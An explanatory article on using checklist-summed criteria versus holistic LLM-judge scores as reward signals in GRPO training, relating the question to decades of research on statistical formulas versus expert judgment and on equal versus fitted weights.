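# Checklists of Simple Criteria versus Holistic Model Judgment as Reward Signals

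## Two ways to score a response, and what is being compared

Large language models first learn by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train them further on prompts. The model writes a response, a grader gives it a numerical score for quality, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is the *reward signal*, and the model in training is the *policy*. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a short program can produce the score by comparing the policy's final answer with the solution. Most requests, such as those for medical advice or a letter of condolence, have no solution to compare with, so developers often use a second model as the grader.

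The second model can read the response and return one overall rating, a *holistic score*. Or it can judge the response against a *checklist* of simple *criteria*, such as "states the correct dose", giving a yes or no on each, and a fixed formula then adds the verdicts into a *summed score*. Most machine-learning papers call the checklist a *rubric*, a term that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces to educational measurement. Psychologists have studied a similar choice in people since the 1950s, and have usually found that a simple sum of well-chosen facts about a case predicts its outcome better than an expert's overall impression. How far that finding applies to rewards for language models depends partly on which grading methods are compared.

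### How scores change a policy

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that shows the mechanism simply. GRPO is also the usual choice in this field. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists it more often than any other optimizer.

For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. A grader gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the rewards into *advantages* by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

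$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in a response with a positive advantage, and lowers it for a response with a negative advantage. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the process stable. The policy then writes new responses and the cycle repeats. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

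Suppose four responses receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding 0.1 to every reward, or halving every reward, would leave the advantages unchanged. If all four responses received 0.6, the policy would learn nothing from the prompt in that round. The grader therefore contributes the order of the responses within a group and their relative spacing. It can be far too lenient and still train a policy well, but it is of little use if it cannot tell apart sixteen attempts at the same prompt, even if it separates good answers from bad ones across different prompts.

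Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that any constant common to two responses' rewards cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. In a checklist with yes/no verdicts, every criterion that both responses meet cancels in the same way. A criterion that the whole group meets, or the whole group fails, has no effect on training, however large its weight.

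### Where the scores come from

Two kinds of grader are in common use. One is the *reward model*, a network trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response a person preferred. Given a new response, it outputs one number. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as recent machine learning. Nobody writes down the standard a reward model applies; the model learns it from the preference data. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such models tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting.

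An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade responses. The prompt can be very short. In one baseline from Gunjal and colleagues, the judge gets the question and the response and rates overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). The researchers rescale the rating to between 0 and 1 and use it as the reward. This is a holistic score, as is the output of an ordinary reward model.

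The same judge can also fill in a checklist. For a checklist with $k$ criteria, Gunjal and colleagues compute the summed score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. They call this *explicit aggregation*. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts whose checklists differ in length. Under GRPO the division changes nothing within a group, because it shrinks every reward by the same factor. Only the ratios between the weights matter.

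With *unit weights*, every criterion counts the same. This requires that a yes is always good and that all criteria share a common scale. Yes/no verdicts share a scale automatically, but some systems instead record how strongly the judge leans toward yes. Equal weights can then mislead because, as Fan and colleagues show, a criterion moves the total more if the judge's scores for satisfied and unsatisfied responses are far apart.

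### The formula on a real checklist

Gunjal and colleagues released RaR-Medicine, a set of about 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own checklist. The language model GPT-4o wrote the checklists, which average 7.5 criteria, with access to a reference answer for each prompt. One prompt describes a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. It gives his blood values, including a base deficit of −40 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer gives the full correction as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction has its own risks.

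An invented response cites the patient's weight and blood values, reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis that calls for caution, and derives the 780 mEq step by step. It warns against correcting the whole deficit quickly, so it recommends half, 390 mEq, over four hours. It meets every checklist criterion except the one on dose, because its dose is 2.6 times the one in the reference answer.

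| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Given weight | Verdict | Points, given weights | Points, unit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula correctly | Essential | 5 | yes | 5 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 4 | yes | 4 | 1 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before the adjusted dose | Important | 3 | yes | 3 | 1 |
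| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 | yes | 3 | 1 |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis needing caution | Optional | 2 | yes | 2 | 1 |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 | no | 0 | 1 (reversed) |
| Total | | 21 | | 17 | 6 |

With the given weights, the response scores 17/21, or 0.81. The last criterion describes a fault, so to give every criterion a weight of 1, we have to reverse it to "mentions the risks of rapid overcorrection", which the response does. The response then scores 6/7, or 0.86.

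Because the pitfall's weight is negative, a flawless response would earn 22 points out of 21. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this in their training runs by phrasing pitfalls positively and replacing the individual weights with one per category: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. Under that scheme, the invented response earns 4.3 out of 5.3, which is again 0.81, although the pitfall has moved from the lightest item on the list to nearly the heaviest.

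With either set of weights, a response that gets the doctor's one question wrong scores above 0.8. A bare reply of "about 150 mEq over four hours", which has the right dose and nothing else, would score 4/21, or 0.19, with the given weights and 1/7, or 0.14, with unit weights. If a GRPO group held just these two responses, training would move the policy toward the long answer with the wrong dose. A sum allows this *compensation*, in which points gained on some criteria make up for points lost on others. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions to the model that wrote the checklists define an essential criterion as one where, "if missing, the response is invalid", but in the sum, a missing essential item lowers the score by five points out of 21.

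The weights have less effect here than one might expect, partly because of how GRPO normalizes rewards. If the responses in a group differ only in whether the dose is right, the gap between right and wrong is 5/21 with the given weights and 1/7 with unit weights, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages the same. The weights start to matter when responses do better on different criteria, such as when one has the right dose and another has the better explanation.

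### Naming the criteria and combining them

Moving from a holistic score to a weighted sum involves writing down what a good response contains and using a formula to weigh the parts. The first change is possible without the second. In what Gunjal and colleagues call *implicit aggregation*, the judge receives the full checklist, including the categories, with an instruction to "consider all rubrics holistically", and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The result is a *checklist-guided overall score*, which uses written criteria but does not fix how much a wrong dose lowers the rating relative to a missing explanation.

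The first question is whether naming the criteria helps, and the second is whether a formula or a judge should combine them once they are named. The formal description in Shan and Shao's survey also separates these steps, with one component that produces the criteria, another that scores the response on each, and a third that turns those scores into feedback. Fan and colleagues divide the last step further, into the weights and the rule that maps and combines the scores. Five designs follow.

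| Design | Written criteria | What combines the parts | Score of the invented response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | no | the judge or reward model | up to the grader |
| Checklist-guided overall score | yes | the judge | up to the judge |
| Unit-weighted sum | yes | a count | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum | yes | a sum with chosen weights | 0.81 |
| Non-additive rule | yes | a formula with, for example, a veto | 0, if a wrong dose is a veto |

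Sums are the default, but some systems use the approach in the last row. Chen and colleagues describe Rubicon, a system with a library of more than 10,000 criteria that includes veto mechanisms.

Comparing holistic scores with checklist-guided overall scores tests the effect of naming the criteria, since a judge does the combining in both cases. The effect of the combining method can be tested by comparing checklist-guided overall scores with a sum, but other things usually change as well. In the version of Gunjal and colleagues, the sum uses separate yes/no verdicts, while the guided judge reads all the criteria together and gives a score on a ten-point scale. A stricter experiment would collect the verdicts once and give them to both a formula and a judge.

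Some arguments for checklists also blur the distinction. Chen and colleagues contrast scalar rewards, which collapse several dimensions of quality into one number, with rubric rewards, which keep them separate. A developer can inspect the separate verdicts, but the policy usually receives one number per response, as it would with a holistic score, because the system adds up the verdicts before an ordinary GRPO update.

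The classic studies of experts mainly address how to combine information. In the typical design, the expert and the formula both receive the same *cues*, such as test scores and school grades, and both predict an *outcome*, such as later performance. Because the researcher has already chosen and coded the cues, the comparison is only of how the expert and the formula combine them. Psychologists often call the outcome "the criterion", whereas a criterion in a rubric is much closer to a cue.

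Many comparisons in AI test whether writing criteria down helps. The headline result of Gunjal and colleagues is a relative gain of up to 31% on a medical benchmark for a checklist-guided overall score over a plain holistic one. Neither score is calculated by adding up criteria with a formula, so the result supports writing criteria down but doesn't test the psychologists' claim about formulas.

Even as evidence about naming, such a result should be interpreted carefully, because a checklist can give the judge information as well as structure. The bicarbonate checklist includes the dose, so a judge using it only has to look for 150 mEq in the response, while a holistic judge has to know or work out the right amount. Gunjal and colleagues included two designs that help separate these effects. In one, the judge sees the reference answer but no checklist and gives an overall rating. In the other,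 it applies four equally weighted generic criteria, including concision and freedom from factual error, which name qualities to look for without giving away any answers.

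## Studies of experts against simple formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do from a file of facts, such as test scores and a work history. In the clinical method, an expert reads the file and makes a prediction. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, often an equation, turns the facts into a prediction. Grove and Meehl kept this definition in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). Under either method, the data can include human impressions, such as an interviewer's ratings. The mechanical method corresponds to a summed score. The clinical method is closest to a checklist-guided overall score, since the expert sees the facts but has no rule for weighing them.

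The earliest study Meehl found tested a checklist with unit weights. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would reoffend. He picked 21 factors, such as the type of offense and whether the man had held a job, scored each 0 or 1, and added them up. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports the results. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists had judged the same population. When they expected a man to keep his parole, one was right 85% of the time and the other 80%. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's checklist, with ten favorable factors as the dividing line, was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% when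 it predicted a violation. It was about as accurate as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, and it also gave predictions for men whom the psychiatrists had marked as uncertain.

In another study, Ted Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939 (Meehl, quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). A clerk put two numbers for each student into a regression equation, a weighted sum with weights fitted to past cases. The numbers were the student's high-school rank and entrance-test score, and the clinical psychologists who made the other predictions had both of these and much more (Harford 2026, *The surprising power of simple predictions*). *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues 2013) lists the correlations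 between the predictions and the students' later grades, called *validities*, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the 73 men, the validity was 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the psychologists. For the 89 women, it was 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the psychologists.

Meehl kept collecting such studies for decades and found that formulas seldom did worse than experts and often did much better. By 1965 he had found only one study in which the experts did better, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg soon disputed that one.

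### An admissions committee and a set of biopsies

The best-known case comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes 111 students admitted to the University of Oregon's psychology department between 1964 and 1967. In the spring of 1969, faculty members rated the students they knew well on a scale from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three cues in the application file: the student's score on the standardized Graduate Record Examination (GRE), undergraduate grade average, and the selectivity of their college.

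The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings. A regression on the three cues reached 0.38 under cross-validation, in which the researcher fits the weights on part of the sample and tests them on the rest. Dawes then put the three cues on a common scale and added them, which gave 0.48. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the outcome that the prediction accounts for, so the committee's ratings accounted for about 4% of the variation in faculty ratings, the regression 14% and the unweighted sum 23%.

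Dawes could calculate the committee's correlation of 0.19 from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee's rating scale changed slightly from year to year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the result for the plain sum. The committee had also admitted all 23 students, so their ratings covered a narrow range, which tends to lower any correlation. The study is good evidence that three equally weighted cues can predict as well as cues with fitted weights, but on its own it is poor evidence that the committee did worse than either formula.

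A study by Hillel Einhorn (1972), which Dawes also describes, is closer to the way a model grades a response, because the same doctors judged both the individual features and the overall severity. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, coded a set of features in each, and then rated how severe the disease was overall. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with survival times. The correlations were close to zero, and in some of them higher severity ratings went with longer survival. The features the doctors had coded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them by regression.

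The doctors had therefore recorded useful information that their overall ratings did not reflect. But Einhorn fitted the regression's weights to the survival times, so the result does not show that a count of the same features, which uses no survival data, would have done well.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

Fitting weights to outcomes requires past cases with known outcomes. A researcher can also derive weights from an expert by running a regression that predicts the expert's *ratings* of many cases from the cues. The resulting formula imitates the expert, and the researcher uses it in the expert's place. Psychologists call this *bootstrapping*, a term statisticians use for something else. The formula's only information about outcomes comes from the expert, so one might expect it to predict them slightly less well than the expert does.

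A formula fitted to a judge's own predictions is usually more accurate than the judge. Goldberg (1970) gave 29 clinical psychologists the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, each with 11 scores, and asked them to judge whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of the 29, a formula fitted to the psychologist's own judgments predicted the eventual diagnosis better than the psychologist did. Wiggins and Kohen (1971) asked graduate students at the University of Illinois to predict the first-year grades of 90 other graduate students from 10 measures. Every judge did worse than the formula fitted to that judge's predictions.

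Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby (1976) asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average and their models 72%, and Libby reported that 77% of the officers did better than their models. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had distributions heavily skewed by a few extreme values. He rescaled the ratios, rebuilt the models, and found that 72% of them now did better than the officers they modeled. The officers' judgments were the same in both analyses, so the result depended on how the analyst coded the ratios. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers beat it.

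Goldberg, Dawes and others attributed the success of these models to consistency. An expert has a sensible policy but applies it unevenly, because of distractions and the influence of the previous case, while the formula applies it the same way every time. If consistency is the full explanation, the expert's particular weights should matter. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan (1974) tested this by replacing those weights with random ones. For each of five datasets, they created 10,000 formulas. They put the cues on a common scale and gave each weight the correct sign and a random size. The table gives the validities Dawes reports for the datasets.

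| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
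| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

On average, the random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than both in every row. Beyond the choice of cues, the judges mostly contributed the knowledge that high grades are a good sign and a high psychosis score is a bad one. Random weights can do this well partly because a sum of cues that tend to rise together changes little when the weights change.

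Only the psychologists and the admissions committee were experts at their task. The judges of grades were students, and those in the ellipse task were laboratory subjects. The psychologists did slightly worse on average than the equal-weight formula, 0.28 against 0.34, and five of the 29 beat it. None beat the regression, which was fitted to 861 patients and did much better than equal weights. Equal weights do best when there are too few cases to estimate better weights.

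### Random weights against professional assessors

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the random-weight test with better data. They used three sets of records from a management consulting firm, covering 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial company and a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates and assessment training watched the candidates in interviews, group discussions and office exercises, rated each one on seven dimensions, including communication and leadership, and then gave an overall rating. The outcome was a supervisor's later rating of the candidate's work.

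The formulas used the assessors' own ratings on the seven dimensions, so the comparison tests only the final step, combining those ratings. In one simulation, the researchers drew seven positive weights at random and applied them to every candidate. In another, they drew new weights for each candidate, so leadership might count heavily for one person and hardly at all for the next. They ran each simulation 10,000 times.

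Yu and Kuncel report that in two of the three datasets, the assessors' validity fell within the range produced by random weights redrawn for every candidate. In the third, it was at the low end of the range for random weights that stayed fixed. In these data, adjusting the weights for each person, such as counting leadership more for some candidates than for others, helped no more than random adjustments would have, though the assessors may have been responding to something real about the candidates.

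### How large the advantage is

Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. According to Recht, the formula was clearly better, by roughly five percentage points or more, in 46% of their 136 comparisons. The two were about equal in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. A later review of 48 comparisons by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that the formula was better in 52%, the two were about equal in 38%, and the experts were better in 10%.

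Experts thus did as well as the formula or better in about half of all comparisons. Dawes wrote in 1979 that no study had shown experts to be superior when both sides used the same codable information. The later tallies show that his claim is too strong as a general rule, although they include comparisons that do not meet his condition. They are consistent with the weaker claim that using the formula rarely reduces accuracy and often improves it.

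For hiring and university admissions, Kuncel and colleagues combined 25 samples from 17 studies. Regression weights fit chance patterns in the sample they come from, so their validity looks higher there than it will be on new cases. To correct for this bias in favor of the formula, the researchers give two estimates. The moderate one assumes that the user has good weights for the whole population, and the strict one assumes that the user takes weights from one sample and applies them to another.

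| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula, moderate estimate | Formula, strict estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's advantage in predicting job performance is large on both estimates, but on the strict estimate it disappears for advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades. In many of these studies the experts had more information about the candidates than the formula used, which makes it harder to attribute the remaining gaps to the experts knowing too little.

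Before any correction, the experts did better than the formula in one of the 25 samples, a 1964 study of 38 graduate students in which faculty ratings reached 0.74 and a weighted sum 0.54. The eight samples that used unit weights are the most relevant to checklists. A unit-weighted sum has no fitted weights, so the correction does not apply to it. The sum did better than the experts in all eight, by between 0.07 and 0.17.

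### Why experts lose

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He and Corrigan had written that all the skill lies in picking the right variables and then being able to add. An admissions officer knows that grades and test scores both matter, and that more of each is better. But if one applicant has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7, the officer can't decide between them without knowing how widely each number varies among applicants and how well each predicts success. Few people know this. A formula that first puts both numbers on a common scale accounts for the spread, and equal weights are a reasonable guess at how well each predicts success.

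Harford argues that even the crudest rule depends on expertise to choose its variables, and that a formula for marital happiness based on rainfall in Nigeria would be just as simple but useless. For a reward signal, the model or person who writes the checklist supplies that expertise by choosing the criteria.

Psychologists have a more exact way to separate the sources of error, called the *lens model*. It begins with two regressions on the same cues, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts the judge's ratings. The judge's validity $r_a$ is then

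$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcome and its best linear formula, and measures how predictable the outcome is. $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them, and measures the judge's consistency. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is high if the judge weighs the cues about right. $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, which is positive if the judge uses relevant information that no weighted sum of the cues captures.

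If $R_e$ is 0.6, $G$ is 0.9, $R_s$ is 0.75 and $C$ is 0, the judge's validity is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75, or about 0.41. Replacing the judge with the model of the judge removes the inconsistency and raises validity to 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. To match the model, the judge would need enough insight beyond the formula to offset the inconsistency, which here means a $C$ of about 0.26. Kuncel and colleagues cite a review of lens-model studies by Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), which found that $C$ is typically zero or very small.

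If inconsistency is the main problem, another remedy is to keep the overall judgment but average it across several judges, which cancels much of the random variation. Kuncel and colleagues consider this the most promising way to improve expert assessments. The equation would apply equally well to a language model judge, but the typical values of $R_s$ and $C$ come from human judges.

All these studies have an outcome to check against. A letter of condolence may have none, and Dawes also describes a case without one. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and the city argued over which bullet was better. Hammond and Adelman (1976) asked the policymakers what a bullet should do and got three criteria: stopping an attacker, limiting serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each criterion. The policymakers could not agree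 on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

This case is weak evidence for equal weights in particular. Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any set of positive weights would have picked one of those eight. Much of the gain came from naming the criteria and rating them separately, and the case includes no test of whether the council would have chosen worse given the same ratings.

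### What the rules of comparison favor

Recht accepts the evidence but thinks the result is less surprising than it seems. Meehl considered only problems with a short list of possible outcomes. He required that the formula get whatever information the expert gets, in a form a machine can process, and he judged the expert and the formula by their average success over many cases. Recht argues that, under these rules, a statistical formula is the best predictor almost by definition.

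The argument starts by sorting people into groups with identical files. Let $x$ stand for the contents of a file, $n_x$ for the number of people who have that file out of $N$ in total, and $q_x$ for the share of them who have the outcome in question, such as a new offense. Let $S(p, y)$ be the penalty for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Anyone who gives the same prediction $p(x)$ to all people with the same file has an average penalty of

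$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{x} \frac{n_x}{N}\,\bigl[\,q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\,\bigr]$$

The rate $q_x$ is the only fact about the people in each group that enters the sum, so the best prediction depends only on that rate. Suppose that 100 prisoners have identical files, that 30 of them will reoffend, and that the penalty is the squared error. Predicting 0.3 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.21, the lowest that a single prediction can achieve. An expert who predicts 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half would average 0.25. The expert's predictions also average 0.3, but the penalty is higher because the differences between them are noise.

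Experts object that they notice things the file leaves out. Meehl replied that such hunches should be judged by how often they prove right, which again means counting successes. Recht uses the term *metrical determinism* for the idea that once everyone agrees to score by averages, the scoring rule determines the best method.

The argument is sound for the best possible formula, which uses the true rates or good estimates of them from past cases. It does not cover the formulas that matter most for checklists, such as Burgess's count, Dawes's equal weights and random weights, which do not estimate $q_x$ for each kind of file. The rules do not guarantee that such crude sums will beat a trained professional. Studies have found that they often do, which shows how far professionals fall short of what their information allows.

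Recht's conditions are more useful as a guide to where the finding applies. Training a language model meets the condition about averages reasonably well, since a reward acts through its effect over many thousands of responses. The condition about information is harder to meet, because a holistic judge reads the whole response while the sum uses only the verdicts on the listed criteria. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) quotes a 1989 review by Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, which found that extra information often did nothing to close the gap between human experts and formulas. But that information was typically an interview on top of good test scores, and a checklist of seven items may omit much more. Meehl also thought that open-ended questions still needed an expert, and deciding what a good answer to a new prompt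 should contain is an open-ended question.

The economists Manski and Sheshinski make a different criticism, which is that the medical studies compare predictions of illness, whereas a doctor has to choose a treatment. The right choice also depends on how much the patient would gain or suffer from each option. One American guideline recommends routine screening for breast cancer if a woman's five-year risk is below 1.7% and something more aggressive if it is higher. Under that rule, a doctor who estimates the risk at 40% when it is really 5% still chooses correctly, while one who estimates 1.5% when it is really 2% chooses wrongly despite a much smaller error.

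Many of the studies recorded only a yes or no from the doctor, which loses even more information. A "no" means only that the doctor thinks the illness is less likely than not, so estimates of 1.5% and 40% would both count as "no". Manski and Sheshinski conclude that this research is not enough to show that doctors should follow guidelines instead of their own judgment.

Remus and Jenicke (1978) had raised a similar objection to Dawes, arguing that correlations don't reflect how much worse some mistakes are than others. Dawes replied that most such decisions are choices among candidates. A department with a fixed number of places needs to rank its applicants correctly, and a correlation reflects rank well. This reply is weak for a doctor deciding whether a single patient is above a threshold, but stronger for a reward under GRPO, which also compares candidates. However, GRPO's candidates are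 attempts at the same prompt and usually differ far less than applicants to a graduate school.

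## Why equal weights are hard to beat, and when they fail

In all of Dawes's datasets, equal weights did better than random weights did on average, and where there were few cases they also did better than regression. The first result follows from algebra, and the second from the error that regression introduces when it estimates weights from few cases. Neither explanation requires the cues to be test scores, so both also apply to a checklist, and we can use them to predict when a plain count of criteria will fail.

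### What adding cues does to validity

Suppose there are $k$ cues. Put each one, and the outcome, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and point every cue so that higher is better. Let $v$ be the average validity of the cues and $r$ the average correlation between pairs of them. The covariance of the sum with the outcome is the total of the validities, $kv$. The variance of the sum is 1 for each cue plus the covariances between different cues, which come to $k(k-1)r$. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives the formula that Dawes derives in a footnote:

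$$\text{validity of the sum} = \frac{kv}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)r}}$$

If five cues each have a validity of $v = 0.3$ and are uncorrelated, their sum has a validity of 1.5/√5, or 0.67. If every pair of cues correlates at $r = 0.3$, the sum's validity is 1.5/√11, or 0.45. At $r = 0.8$ it is 1.5/√21, or 0.33, hardly better than one cue alone, because the other four mostly repeat it. Adding more cues of the same kind would not help much. As the number of cues grows, the sum's validity approaches $v/\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.55 for cues that correlate 0.3 and 0.34 for cues that correlate 0.8.

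As long as $r$ is below 1, the sum of the cues is more valid than the average cue. Dawes uses this to explain why equal weights had to beat the average random formula. Each random formula can be treated as a cue. Averaging thousands of them cancels out the differences between the weights and leaves the equal-weight sum, which is therefore more valid than the typical random formula.

### How far two sets of weights can disagree

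Let $a$ and $b$ be two sets of weights for the same standardized cues. If every pair of cues has the same correlation $r$, the covariance of the two weighted sums is

$$S(a,b) = (1-r)\sum_i a_i b_i + r\,\Bigl(\sum_i a_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i b_i\Bigr)$$

and their correlation is $S(a,b)/\sqrt{S(a,a)\,S(b,b)}$. The table compares the weights 3, 2, 1 with the weights 1, 1, 1.

| Correlation between cues | S(a,b) | S(a,a) | S(b,b) | Correlation between the two sums |
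|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| −0.4 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 0.68 |

If 3, 2 and 1 are the best possible weights, the squared correlation between the weighted and plain sums is the share of the predictable variation that the plain sum captures. That share is 93% when the cues agree mildly, 86% when they are unrelated and 46% when they conflict. When cues agree, a case that is high on one tends to be high on the others, so it ranks high under any positive weights. Conflicting cues largely cancel in the plain sum, reducing its variance to 0.6, compared with 4.8 when the cues agree mildly. The little variation that remains depends heavily on the weights.

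The two formulas imply that when cues agree strongly, the choice of weights hardly matters, but adding the cues together gains little. The gain is largest when the cues are uncorrelated, and the weights then matter somewhat more, though still not much.

Samuel Wilks proved a general version of this result for mental tests in 1938. As Wainer (1976) restates it in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, virtually any weighted combination of cues gives the same predictions if there are enough of them, all pointing the right way and positively correlated. Wainer's own theorem covers $k$ uncorrelated cues whose best weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. He calculated that replacing each weight with 0.5 would reduce the share of the outcome's variance explained by less than $k/96$ on average. He concluded that prediction very rarely calls for unequal weights.

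Pijl and Nijsse (1977), in *Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses*, point out that Wainer's figure for the loss from equal weights should be doubled, to $k/48$. Wainer had added up the squared errors over the range of possible weights without dividing by the width of the range, which is one half. They also tried equal weights on Dutch school records, predicting the type of secondary school a pupil reached from two or three cues at a time. The loss was usually small, but in two analyses it exceeded 6% of the variance.

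A more serious problem is that the theorem cannot apply to more than three cues. Rozeboom (1979) shows in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting* that uncorrelated cues with weights averaging 0.5 explain at least $k/4$ of the variance. Four such cues would already explain all of it, with no room for the weights to differ. Rozeboom offers an approximation that works for any number of cues. The squared correlation between a weighted and an unweighted sum is about

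$$\frac{1}{1 + V^2(1-\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

where $V$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and $\alpha$ approaches 1 as the cues become more numerous or agree more. When every pair of cues has the same correlation, the result is exact.

The bicarbonate checklist from RaR-Medicine has seven criteria, with weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 after the pitfall criterion is reversed. If the criteria have equal spread and are uncorrelated across responses, the weighted score has a correlation of 0.92 with a plain count of the criteria met. If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.3 instead, that figure rises to 0.98. It falls to 0.82 when the pairwise correlation is −0.1, and to 0.57 when it is −0.15, which is close to the lowest value that all pairs of seven criteria can share. Whether the weights matter therefore depends more on how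 the criteria correlate across the responses than on the weights themselves.

An average correlation can hide separate groups of criteria that are unrelated to each other. Suppose half the criteria concern medical accuracy and half concern tone, and that the criteria within each half agree with each other but are unrelated to those in the other half. The checklist then behaves like two uncorrelated cues. Giving accuracy three times the weight of tone produces a score that correlates only 0.89 with the plain count, however long the checklist is. Rozeboom advises that small whole-number weights are enough when items are fairly numerous and moderately similar, and that a second digit of precision is generally wasted effort.

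### Cues that pull against each other

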